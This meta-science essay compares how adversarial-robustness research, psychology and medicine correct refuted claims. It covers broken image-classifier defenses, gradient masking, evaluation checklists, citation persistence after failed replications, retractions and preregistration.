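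An attack is decisive only against a narrow claim, such as a robustness figure for one network at one limit on pixel changes. Researchers can keep the idea behind a defense however many versions of it are broken, and sometimes they are right to, as with adversarial training. Psychologists make the same distinction when a replication fails, as Baumeister did when he rejected the letter task but kept the theory of ego depletion.

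Authors can also narrow the claim further. Sabre's authors said that attacks which don't use gradients lay outside their threat model, but an attacker who can compute gradients is free to ignore them. They also said they had never meant the defense to withstand future attacks, only the ones in the paper. That would make the claim nearly impossible to refute, but also useless, since real attackers don't restrict themselves to a published list. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to a defense's stated threat model, which is fair only if its authors state it before the attack. Psychologists fix their analysis before collecting data for much the same reason.

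Robustness researchers can conclude less from a failed attack than psychologists can from a failed replication. A defense is claimed to withstand every permitted change to an input, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of those changes. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a determined attacker might find it directly. Attacks also fail very often because someone has applied them wrongly. A mathematical proof avoids both problems, but the usual proofs guarantee robustness only for the specific images on which they were computed.

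A null result from a large psychology study is informative. The 23-laboratory test of ego depletion ruled out its procedure having an effect anywhere near as large as the earlier review had found. With enough participants, psychologists can show that an effect is real or that it is negligible, whereas robustness researchers can show that a defense fails but need a proof to show that it works.

### What this explains about speed

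Because a working attack is a counterexample, it mainly shortens the argument that follows the first test. The first prominent failed replication of ego depletion came in 2014, and psychologists were still publishing large tests of the effect seven years later. In contrast, nearly all the teams that built the thirteen defenses had accepted the attacks by the time the attacks were made public.

This difference can't directly account for the sixteen years before 2014, because there was no prominent failed replication to argue about then. The intervals given earlier also exclude the years of argument, since they end at the first public refutation even if hardly anyone accepts it. The difference therefore explains less of the measured gap between the fields than one might expect.

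This difference in conclusiveness may indirectly explain some of the gap in correction speed. An attacker knows that an afternoon's work will settle the question if it succeeds, while a psychologist who can recruit only 20 people per group may reasonably not bother with a replication whose failure would persuade almost nobody. False findings would then go untested for longer, though nobody seems to have measured how much longer.

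A decisive argument settles a dispute only if someone uses it. Carlini and colleagues published the point about the grey square in their 2019 guide, five years before IEEE S&P accepted Sabre.

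## Did researchers stop citing refuted work, and was the published record amended?

For at least the first few years after a finding was refuted, psychologists kept citing it almost as often as before. In medicine, citations fall by about two thirds when a journal retracts a paper, but journals seldom retract a paper just because a better study has contradicted it. Nobody appears to have measured what happens to citations of broken defenses, and the conferences that published those defenses have done very little to mark them as broken.

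Citations are only a rough guide to uptake. Researchers may cite a refuted paper to criticise it or to tell the history of an idea, and they can abandon an idea without citing anything. The most informative studies therefore look at what the citing authors wrote about the paper.

### Ego depletion after the 23-laboratory test

In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) tracked citations of five psychology papers whose findings large replications had contradicted. Two were about ego depletion. Another reported that people find cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a kind of smile. The other two claimed that reminders of money or the sight of an American flag shift people's social and political views. The replications found effects close to zero and had between 23 and 211 times as many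 participants as the originals, so readers could hardly dismiss them as too small.

The researchers read 604 articles that cited the original studies, from the year before each replication and the years after it, up to 2019. They counted a citation as favourable if the article used the original finding to support a positive claim about the effect. The 1998 paper on ego depletion received 191 citations in 2015, the year before the 23-laboratory test, and 199 in 2019. Of the sampled citations, 79% were favourable before the test and 77% were afterwards. Only 20% of the citing articles in 2017 also cited the test, and by 2019 the share had fallen to 18%.

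Between 2015 and 2019, yearly citations of the smiling paper fell from 56 to 41, and the share that were favourable fell from 88% to 78%. The share of citing articles that mentioned the failed replication rose from 13% to 41%.

The other ego depletion paper, a small 2014 study, had supplied the procedure for the 23-laboratory test. It had only 36 citations, but more than 88% of the articles citing it after the test also cited the test. Its readers were presumably specialists, whereas people cite the 1998 paper when they need a reference for the idea of limited willpower, perhaps in an article about dieting or management. Many of them probably never checked whether later tests supported the idea.

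Researchers can have good reasons to still believe a finding after a failed replication, but only some of those who cited the originals gave any. In 60 articles, the writers cited both an original and its replication and still sided with the original, and in 31 of those they defended it. Across all the articles, Hardwicke and colleagues counted 58 arguments for the originals. Forty-five blamed differences in method or circumstances, 11 cited other evidence, and two questioned the replicators' skill. Original authors helped write only three of the articles containing such arguments, so the resistance didn't come just from people protecting their own work.

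These replications were some of the best publicised in psychology, and they changed little within three to five years, so an obscure failed replication probably changes even less.

### Why the larger studies disagree

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published 100 replications, which let researchers compare citations across many papers. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, examined 95 of them and found little evidence that the replication results had changed how often people cited the originals. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, studied 98 and estimated that a failed replication lowered citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, but he could not distinguish this from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original also cited the replication project.

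*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) combined some of the same psychology papers with others from economics, *Nature* and *Science*. Half of the 80 papers had failed to replicate, and by the end of 2019 these had received on average 153 more citations than the rest, or about 16 more a year. After the replications came out, the yearly gap narrowed by only about one citation, which could easily be due to chance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that referees apply lower standards to more interesting results, though they can't test this with their data.

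Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read a large sample of the later citations and found that 12% acknowledged the failure to replicate. That is much higher than von Hippel's 3%, partly because they also counted citations that mentioned a failure reported elsewhere. Both shares are below the 18% to 41% that Hardwicke and colleagues found for the two best-known papers by 2019. Each of those two papers had its own replication paper, whereas the Open Science Collaboration reported a few dozen failures among a hundred results.

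Clark and colleagues estimated that citations fell 14% after a failed replication, based on 228 papers. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the findings above because they compared each paper with itself. They modelled how citations normally rise and fall as a paper ages, then checked whether the paper's citations dropped below that curve after the failed replication appeared. On average, predicted citations fell from 24.1 to 20.8 a year.

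The decline in citations also grew with time. Projecting their main model five years past the failed replication gives a shortfall of about 46%, and their alternative models give 19% to 57%. These projections use the published coefficients and assume that the decline keeps growing steadily. The average decline is much smaller partly because many of the papers had failed to replicate only a year or two before the data ended.

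Clark and colleagues' design can't show that the failed replications caused the decline in citations. They acknowledge that other criticism of the same findings, or of the methods behind them, could have produced it. Psychologists also became warier of small, striking studies in general after 2012, so citations of such papers might have fallen anyway. In addition, replicators tend to choose famous findings, and once a paper's citations have peaked, they can only fall.

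The studies disagree less than they seem to. Clark and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 100 papers that failed to replicate for an 80% chance of detecting an immediate drop in citations, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had 40. Von Hippel did estimate a decline, of 5% to 9%, and his sample was too small to rule out a somewhat larger one. Follow-up was also often short. The *Nature* and *Science* replications appeared in 2018, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could follow those papers for only about a year, too little time for a slow decline to show. A small initial drop that grows over several years would fit most of the psychology results.

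*Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) examined 204 economics papers that somebody had tried to replicate, 111 of them with a negative result. It matched each one with unreplicated papers from the same field and year whose citations had followed nearly the same course. For instance, a paper with 2, 5 and 8 citations in successive years is a closer match for one with 2, 6 and 7 than for one with 1, 4 and 10, although all three total 15. This method accounts for a paper's fame better than comparing its citations with its own earlier ones.

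They found no sign that negative replications reduced citations. However, they left out papers that more than one team had tried to replicate, which excluded some of the best-known failures, where a drop in citations would be easiest to see.

A larger study, *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, 2026), is under way. It uses a database of more than 1,000 replications from several fields to compare papers that failed to replicate with matched papers. It also tests whether the effect of a failed replication depends on the journal's rank and on whether the paper is free to read, which could show when failed replications get noticed. The researchers announced preliminary results for a conference talk in May 2026.

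### Vitamin E, and what a retraction does

Medical researchers also keep citing contradicted claims with approval. In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007) read a sample of the articles citing the two 1993 papers that had linked vitamin E to less heart disease. In 2005, five years after the large HOPE trial had found no benefit, half of the citing articles still favoured vitamin E. Support was much less common among articles that also cited the trial.

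Favourable citations were no less common when the refutation was older. By 1996, large trials had contradicted the idea that beta-carotene prevents cancer, yet ten years later 62.5% of the articles citing a well-known 1981 paper on it were still favourable. The figure was almost the same for a paper suggesting that oestrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease, which trials had contradicted more recently. Nearly all of these articles appeared in specialist journals. Some of the researchers who wrote them may have had real objections to the trials, as the defenders of vitamin E and oestrogen did, but those who cited beta-carotene favourably did not discuss the contrary evidence.

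Medical practice can change much faster than citations. American prescriptions of the hormone combination tested in the Women's Health Initiative fell by two thirds within a year of the 2002 results. Citation counts can therefore understate how quickly patients stop receiving a useless or harmful treatment.

Citations fall steeply after a journal retracts a paper. Coupé and Reed cite two studies that compared retracted biomedical papers with similar papers that were not retracted. Yearly citations fell by 65% in one and 69% in the other, several times the average decline that Clark and colleagues found after failed replications. Related papers by other people also lost 5% to 10% of their citations. Another study found that researchers who had a paper retracted lost about 7% of the citations to their earlier work, but not when they had reported the error themselves.

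Editors retract papers when fraud or serious error makes the data unreliable, which gives readers a stronger reason to stop citing a paper than a failed replication does. These figures therefore don't show that psychology would correct itself if its journals retracted more papers. The vitamin E papers honestly reported what happened to the nurses and health professionals in their surveys. Their only error was suggesting that the vitamin was responsible, and journals don't retract papers for that.

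Even a notorious retraction does not stop many researchers from citing a paper. Piller (2021), in *Many scientists citing two scandalous COVID-19 papers ignore their retractions*, examined 200 articles that cited the two papers based on Surgisphere's data. More than half cited them as ordinary evidence without mentioning the retractions, which newspapers around the world had reported. Some of those articles had probably been submitted to journals before the retractions.

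*The Lancet* retracted its Surgisphere paper in thirteen days, which was also much faster than usual. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) examined 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and found that retraction took about 33 months on average. The average was 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Journals may well have become faster, but part of the difference must be an artefact, because the study could include a paper from 2009 only if its journal retracted it within about three years.

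### Emails to authors who cited retracted papers

Much of the continued citation of retracted papers seems to happen because researchers don't know about the retractions, but telling them has not yet reduced it. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided nearly 16,000 retracted papers into two groups. Early in 2024 they sent about 247,000 emails telling researchers who had cited papers in one group about the retractions, and none about the other group. Over the year from May 2024, both groups of papers received new citations at practically the same rate.

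Of the 15,667 people who answered a question in the email, 81% said they had not known about any of the retractions it listed. The emails went only to people who had already cited a retracted paper, many of whom may never have intended to cite it again. Most new citations could easily have come from researchers who received no email. The result is evidence against this kind of warning, but a warning that reaches people while they are still writing might work better.

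Several new tools try to do that. FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, a project by researchers who promote open and reproducible work, offers a browser extension that shows known replications next to papers in search results, and an add-on for the reference manager Zotero that labels papers with failed replications. In a planned trial, *FLoRA-Notify*, researchers will email authors whose preprints cite a study that someone has tried to replicate. They will then check whether these authors, who can still revise their text, cite the replication or stop citing the original.

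### Who still cites a broken defense?

Nobody appears to have done a study like these for robustness research, and raw citation counts would be a poor substitute because they also depend on how many papers the field publishes. Suppose the number of papers on adversarial examples grows by 40% a year, while the share citing a broken defense falls by 25% a year (these numbers are invented). The defense's yearly citations then rise by 5% (1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05). After four years it receives 22% more citations a year than at the start, although the share of papers citing it has fallen by more than two thirds.

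A citation count would also combine citations made for very different reasons. Someone who cites defensive distillation today may be describing the field's history, warning readers about weak tests, comparing a new defense with an old one, or recommending the method. Every attack paper adds to the citation count of the defense it breaks. Hardwicke and colleagues dealt with both problems by reading the citing passages and comparing each paper with everything else published in the same journal and year. Anyone could do the same with the seven broken defenses from ICLR 2018 and the other papers accepted there.

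Some indirect evidence suggests that robustness researchers hear about refutations more often than psychologists do. The August 2016 paper by Carlini and Wagner has far more citations than the paper on defensive distillation, the defense it broke, and the ICLR study has far more than the paper on any of the seven defenses it broke. In von Hippel's psychology sample, by contrast, fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication project. The comparison makes robustness research look somewhat better than it is, because many people cite the 2016 paper for its attacks, which became standard tools for testing their own models, and may have no interest in distillation.

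Some of the field's software also includes warnings about refuted defenses. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that began at IBM, provides ready-made versions of PixelDefend and thermometer encoding. Its documentation has a warning about the limitations of both defenses and a reference to the ICLR study. Someone reading the 1998 ego depletion paper in a journal's archive would see no such warning.

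The methods that defense designers build on are perhaps better evidence than the papers they cite. Most of the models near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard use some form of adversarial training, which held up in the ICLR study, and hardly any use ideas from the defenses that the study broke. But many defenses based on the broken ones would be of kinds that RobustBench excludes, so they wouldn't appear there even if researchers were still producing them in large numbers.

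None of this gives a rate of decline in citations to compare with Clark's 14% or the two-thirds drop after a retraction. Many researchers evidently learned of the most famous breaks. It is much less clear whether they learned of breaks in the dozens of lesser-known defenses, particularly those that got half a page in an attack paper that covered a dozen others.

### Correction notices, and conferences without them

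Journals can at least attach a notice to a flawed paper. *Correction notices in psychology* reports about one correction per 100 articles, which is very low compared with the number of errors people find when they look. In the check of 35 articles with open data described earlier, 13 still had at least one value that the checkers could not reproduce even with the original authors' help. All 35 came from one journal, *Cognition*, so the error rate elsewhere may differ, but it would have to be far lower for one correction per 100 articles to be enough.

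Retractions are rarer still. *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023* (Van Noorden, 2023) reports that journals across all fields retract roughly one paper in 500, a proportion that had more than tripled in a decade, largely because publishers found batches of fake articles. Neither figure shows much about how journals treat refuted claims. Journals may issue a correction to fix a misprinted table, and they usually retract papers because of misconduct or bad data. The 1998 ego depletion paper contains no known error that a correction could fix, and it remains in the journal as printed.

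Machine learning has even less formal correction. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the field's largest conferences have no system for publishing errata and cannot force authors to withdraw a paper. Donoho, whose account of frictionless reproducibility appeared earlier, is a co-author. They also describe a published critique that had drawn only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. That is close to the psychology figures, while the ICLR study was much better known, but one example can't show which is more typical.

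None of the papers on the broken defenses discussed so far appears to have been retracted or corrected. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, and the teams behind nearly all of them accepted the attacks, but they did so in correspondence, which Tramèr and colleagues reported in their own paper. The original papers on the conference websites still give the old accuracy figures, with no warning. Carlini's messages to the program chairs about Sabre led to no action, although the conference's publisher, IEEE, does retract papers.

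The clearest amendment in any of these cases came when Zhang and colleagues replaced their preprint describing an attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* with a corrected version. Researchers whose defense has been broken could just as easily post a new version of their preprint with a note at the top. They have little reason to, since the paper is already on their list of publications and the note would only draw attention to its failure.

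RobustBench partly serves the purpose of errata in other fields. Its tables list the lowest robust accuracy reliably measured for each model, so the figure drops when a better attack appears. They also flag models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. A reader who checks the tables will find the current figure, but few people outside the field would know to look there.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences review and publish refutations in a separate track, with enough prestige that researchers would want to write them. Their sample submission challenges an ICLR 2025 paper on how a language model should choose its next word, which the conference had selected for a talk. Researchers do need that incentive, although attacks have sometimes earned prestige without a special track. The ICLR study, which attacked several defenses, won a best paper award at ICML in 2018. A refutations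 track would mostly help researchers who attack a single defense, because those papers are much harder to publish.

A conference track for refutations would need careful referees. Some of the most experienced attackers in the field produced the faulty attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*. If a conference had published that attack as an official refutation, the conference would have needed a way to correct the refutation as well.

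NeurIPS has moved partway towards the proposal by making reproducibility papers an official track at its December 2026 meeting. How much this helps correct claims about broken defenses depends on what the referees count as reproduction. A paper that only reran a defense's original evaluation, with the same weak attack, would make the false claim look stronger because a second team would have obtained the same result. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has collected reproducibility papers for years, encouraged authors to go beyond rerunning code and test whether a claim holds under new conditions. Trying a new attack on a defense is one such test, so the track could accept refutations if its referees take the same view.

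## Why did the same evaluation errors return after they had been exposed?

Gradient masking, the error exposed when defensive distillation was broken in 2016, was still misleading designers of defenses in 2024. By then, researchers had a name for it, a list of warning signs, a public guide and a test that catches most weak attacks. The error kept returning because a defense can hide its gradient in many ways, and because researchers could publish a defense without showing that the attacks they had tested it against were strong. Psychologists and medical researchers repeated their errors for much longer, but their journals have since changed the rules for publishing results.

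### From distillation to Sabre

When Papernot and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in 2015, they said it worked because it shrank the gradients that attackers used, by a factor of 10^30. Carlini and Wagner broke the defense in 2016 and ended their paper by advising researchers to find out why an attack fails against a new defense, and to look for an argument that nobody could adapt the attack. By May 2017, *Extending Defensive Distillation*, by two of the defense's inventors, described distillation as one of several mechanisms that mask gradients.

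Athalye and colleagues found three kinds of gradient masking in the ICLR 2018 defenses. In the first, gradients were missing or wrong, for instance because the defense rounded its input. In the second, they were random, so a direction that helped an attacker on one run might not help on the next. In the third, they shrank toward zero or grew extremely large because the image passed through a very long chain of calculations.

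They also listed results that should make designers suspicious: an attack that takes many small steps does worse than one that takes a single step, an attack that can't see the gradient beats one that can, or an attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit.

The paper on thermometer encoding already contained one of these signs. It reported 80% accuracy against an attack that used the network's own gradient, but only 67% against images made to fool a different network. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to invent the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote the paper, so expertise in attacks was evidently not enough to prevent the error.

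Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues examined a defense whose designers, Verma and Swami, had denied masking gradients. Swami had also co-written the paper on distillation. The new defense combines many small classifiers, each answering a yes-or-no question about the image, and picks the class whose expected answers best match theirs. Accuracy fell quickly as Verma and Swami allowed larger changes to the image, and they called this "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness. But accuracy was still nearly 40% when each pixel could change by 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same grey square.

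Rounding errors had hidden the gradient. The defense squeezed each classifier's score into the range from 0 to 1 and later took logarithms that roughly undid the squeezing. A score of 20, for example, becomes 0.999999998, which a computer working to about seven digits stores as exactly 1. The gradient it calculates there is zero, so the attack can't tell which way to change the input. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps, changed how the attack measured progress and repeated the attack several times. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 57% to under 5%.

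Another of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked closely resembled distillation. Its highest class score was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant, as in the 2016 attack on distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then attacked the distances that the defense uses to choose a class, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

ME-Net used the ICLR study's method for getting past a step that has no useful gradient. But ME-Net also deletes pixels at random, and its evaluation didn't average the gradient over those random choices. It restarted the attack several times instead, which doesn't help much if every step follows a misleading gradient. Tramèr and colleagues found that several papers had likewise reused an attack on an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

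Not all thirteen failures involved masking. One team trained several networks to disagree with one another, then tested them with attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second type of attack brought it to zero. The more general error was to trust an attack's result without checking whether the attack could be made stronger.

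In 2024, Sabre's designers claimed to have avoided gradient masking because a computer could calculate a gradient at every step of their defense. Carlini showed that each of their first three code releases masked gradients in a different way. In the second, the rounding step had a gradient almost everywhere, but it pointed away from the adversarial examples. The designers' own results on speech recordings included one of the 2018 warning signs, since Sabre's accuracy was higher under a twenty-step attack (96%) than under a single-step attack (91%). They had also compared Sabre with ME-Net without mentioning that ME-Net had been broken, although they told Carlini that they knew.

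*Ensemble everything everywhere* had a better argument. Following its network's gradient from a blank image towards "cat" produces cat-like features, as it does with many networks that really are robust, so the gradient seemed to carry useful information. But Zhang and colleagues point out that ME-Net had also produced recognisable images and had little robustness. A gradient can produce a recognisable cat over a long series of large changes and still be too erratic close to the original image to guide a small change.

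In all these cases, the designers had some reason to believe their results were genuine, but that reason ruled out only some forms of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and measuring it directly, partly because a defense may rely on masking even when its designers try hard to avoid it.

### More adaptive attacks, but weak ones

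Researchers did change how they tested defenses. In the counts given earlier, almost no defense papers used adaptive attacks in 2017. By 2020, ten of thirteen did, according to Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*. These counts come from small groups of papers, but the change was still large and took only three years.

Later defense papers also shared more code. Only four of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked came with complete code, whereas Tramèr and colleagues could get code for all thirteen defenses they attacked. Having the code saves attackers a lot of work. Athalye's team had spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as testing them.

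Attacks still broke all thirteen defenses. It is easy to check whether a paper includes an adaptive attack, but harder to judge whether the attack is any good. The number of papers with adaptive attacks is therefore better evidence of what researchers had come to expect of one another than of how reliable their results were.

### Carlini's three causes

Carlini gives three reasons for the failures. Testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning, who aren't used to thinking like an attacker. There are too few expert reviewers. And authors have no reason to try seriously to break their own defense, because if they succeeded, six months' work would end in a negative result that no conference would publish. He doesn't accuse anyone of running bad tests on purpose. Good attacks take time, and authors with limited time will probably spend it on something else.

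The shortage of reviewers matters because conferences receive so many defenses. Carlini says researchers had submitted 50 to 100 to each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Suppose a conference receives 75, and each has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of getting no reviewer who knows how to test a defense. The chance that at least one gets no such reviewer is then 1 − 0.95^75, or about 98%. So even a conference with mostly competent reviewers would regularly accept a broken defense.

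In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used known techniques to break all thirteen defenses they examined, so a lack of methods can't have been the difficulty by then. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said that researchers had become "really good at knowing how to evaluate correctly, if you try hard", but complained that they couldn't stop publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. If he is right on both points, too few authors were making the effort that correct evaluation required.

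Conferences probably make this worse by rewarding high scores. In Carlini's experience, reviewers reject modest results and want a defense to work in every threat model. A weak attack inflates a defense's score, so poorly tested defenses may be more likely to be accepted. This is an argument from incentives, and nobody appears to have measured how much each of the three causes contributes.

### A checklist, and a planted adversarial example

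The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues mainly addresses the difficulty of testing. It contains a long checklist, with each item included because following it would have exposed the flaw in several defenses that were later broken. Its first instruction is not to follow the list mindlessly. Some bad defenses would satisfy every item, while standard adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, doesn't.

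The guide had less effect than its authors must have hoped, since a checklist can't help if neither authors nor reviewers use it. Two of the three papers that Tramèr and colleagues found without an adaptive attack were at ICLR 2020, whose submission deadline was seven months after the guide came out. Sabre's designers didn't follow at least seven of the guide's recommendations, and a leading security conference still accepted their paper.

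Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a test of the attack itself. When an attack fails, either the defense is strong or the attack is weak. To tell these apart, they modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds one. The guide had briefly suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models, and this test does so with a model as close as possible to the actual defense. For most defenses it works as follows:

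1. Take a test image and make many randomly altered copies. Some differ from it by well under the permitted limit and others by exactly the limit.
2. Run the original and all the copies through the defended network, stopping just before the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of the image into an answer.
3. Train a new last layer to answer "near" for the original and the slightly altered copies, and "far" for the copies at the limit. If it can't separate the two groups perfectly, skip this image.
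4. Attach the new layer to the rest of the network. The original image now gets the answer "near", while some permitted changes to it get "far", so those changes are adversarial examples.
5. Run the attack from the defense's paper on the modified network, and record whether it finds any permitted change that produces "far".
6. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried. If they succeed as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show anything.

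An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The test keeps the earlier layers and whatever masked the gradient in them, so an attack that the masking defeats will usually fail the test too. The new layer's scores cover the same range as the old layer's, because distillation had shown that unusually large scores can stop an attack.

The attacks from eleven of thirteen published papers failed the test. This group of thirteen differs from the earlier one, although several defenses are in both. One defense had not yet been broken, and its original attack scored only 4% on the test. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that part of the network kept changing while the attack ran. After they fixed this and gave the attack more steps, its test score rose to 100% and the defense's accuracy fell from about 60% to at most 1%.

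Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but its designers had set it to push images away from the network's prediction instead of the correct label. When the prediction was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test missed this mistake because its modified network always classifies the original image correctly, so the prediction and the correct label are the same. In the other, the test was too easy because random changes to the image succeeded so often.

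Failing the test doesn't prove that a defense is weak. Four of the thirteen stronger attacks also failed it, even though they had broken the defenses they targeted. All thirteen defenses were weak, so the experiment can't show how often a good evaluation of a sound defense would fail the test.

The web page for *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* suggests that the paper's test could have prevented the publication of eleven flawed defenses. That seems plausible if authors had run it or reviewers had demanded it, since a reviewer can understand a score of 4% without being an expert in attacks. But the test is optional. It was two years old when *Ensemble everything everywhere* appeared, and it was Zhang and colleagues who ran it on the designers' attack, which scored 60%.

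### Small studies, from 1962 onwards

Psychologists had even longer to learn from a warning. In *The Statistical Power of Abnormal-Social Psychological Research* (1962), Jacob Cohen examined 70 articles from one volume of a leading journal and found that their average statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, was 48% for a medium-sized effect.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer repeated the exercise on the journal's 1984 volume in *Do Studies of Statistical Power Have an Effect on the Power of Studies?* (1989). The median power for a medium effect had fallen from 46% to 37%, partly because more researchers corrected for multiple tests, which makes significance harder to reach. Only two of 64 experiments mentioned power, and none estimated it. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Smaldino and McElreath combined 44 such reviews covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect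 a small effect was 24%, with no sign of an increase over the period.

Small studies persisted partly because they made publishable results easier to get. Suppose a psychologist has 200 participants and is looking for an effect that doesn't exist. One study with 100 people per group will produce a significant result 5% of the time. Five studies with 20 per group will produce at least one 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5), and the psychologist can publish that one and leave out the rest. Smaldino and McElreath argue that laboratories working this way publish more, so their methods spread even if nobody is trying to cheat. Authors who test a defense with a weak attack benefit in much the same way.

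Samples in social psychology grew once the replication crisis was under way. *Research in Social Psychology Changed Between 2011 and 2016: Larger Sample Sizes, More Self-Report Measures, and More Online Studies* (Sassenberg and Ditrich, 2019) documents these changes in the field's leading journals. Some of the increase in sample size therefore probably came from switching to cheaper studies, and a large online survey can't replace every laboratory experiment.

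### Promising the analysis in advance

A larger sample doesn't stop researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the best one. Preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they see the data, is meant to prevent this. In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the question and the method before the study begins, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are.

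Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Many of the Registered Reports were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt a finding, so the difference can't all be due to the format. But even if every hypothesis were true, studies with the statistical power that Cohen and his successors measured would support far fewer than 96% of them.

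Preregistration is a weaker safeguard when the journal has not promised to publish the results. In *Comparing Dream to Reality* (2021), Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science* and found that only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. Preregistration was also rare: Hardwicke and colleagues found it in about 3% of a random sample of psychology articles from 2014 to 2017.

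Medicine made registration compulsory earlier. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish trials that were not registered publicly before recruiting patients. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

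Registration could explain the drop because it stops researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, which researchers might once have presented as the main result. But the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened only in 2000, so researchers had planned many of these trials before they could register them there. Ordinary care had also improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. The drop is too large to be chance, but Kaplan and Irvin's comparison of two periods can't show how much of it registration caused.

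Researchers don't always keep to their registered plans. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials from five top medical journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. They wrote to the journals about all 58, but the journals published fewer than half of the letters.

The best-known attempt to show that better methods make psychology replicable had a similar flaw. In *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (2023), Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects using large samples, preregistration and open materials. About 86% of the replications succeeded. Critics then found that the project had begun as a test of whether effects shrink with repetition, and that Protzko and colleagues had not preregistered the analysis behind the title's claim,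 although they reported doing so.

*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, ten months after publishing it. The authors accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the journal's other criticisms. The retraction doesn't show that the 16 effects are false or that preregistration fails. Even before the retraction, the project couldn't have shown that the new practices caused the high success rate, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working in the old way.

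### Which field changed more?

Robustness researchers changed their habits the fastest of the three fields. In about three years, they went from almost never using adaptive attacks to using them in a large majority of papers, whereas psychologists kept running small studies for half a century after Cohen's warning. Robustness researchers also built AutoAttack, a standard test for new defenses, and psychology has no comparable test for new findings.

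Medicine changed its rules the most. Researchers can ignore advice, but they can't publish an unregistered trial in a leading journal that enforces its registration policy. Psychology falls between medicine and machine learning. Registered Reports remove the reward for a positive result, but most psychologists don't publish that way. No major machine learning conference appears to require a planted-example test or any other evidence that an attack is strong enough to test a defense.

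Psychology and medicine, though slower, have somewhat better evidence that their reforms worked. The share of positive findings fell sharply in the heart trials and is much lower in Registered Reports, as expected when researchers can no longer report only their successes. In robustness research, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses in their 2020 study, even though adaptive attacks had become normal by then. But they chose those defenses to illustrate different defensive ideas, and psychologists choose which studies to submit as Registered Reports, so neither group is a random sample of its field.

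Registered Reports would help robustness research more than preregistration alone, which wouldn't solve the problem because announcing a weak attack in advance doesn't make it stronger. If a conference accepted a defense for its idea and a demanding test plan before anyone knew the results, researchers could break their own defense without losing the publication. NeurIPS workshops tried out preregistered papers in 2020 and 2021, though not specifically for defenses, and the main conferences haven't adopted the format.

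## Has correction slowed since the field turned to language models?

Researchers have refuted false claims about language-model defenses roughly as quickly as false claims about image defenses, judging from twelve defenses that one large study attacked in 2025. But it has become harder to agree on what counts as breaking a defense and to check whether an attack has done so, particularly when the model belongs to a company that can change it at any time.

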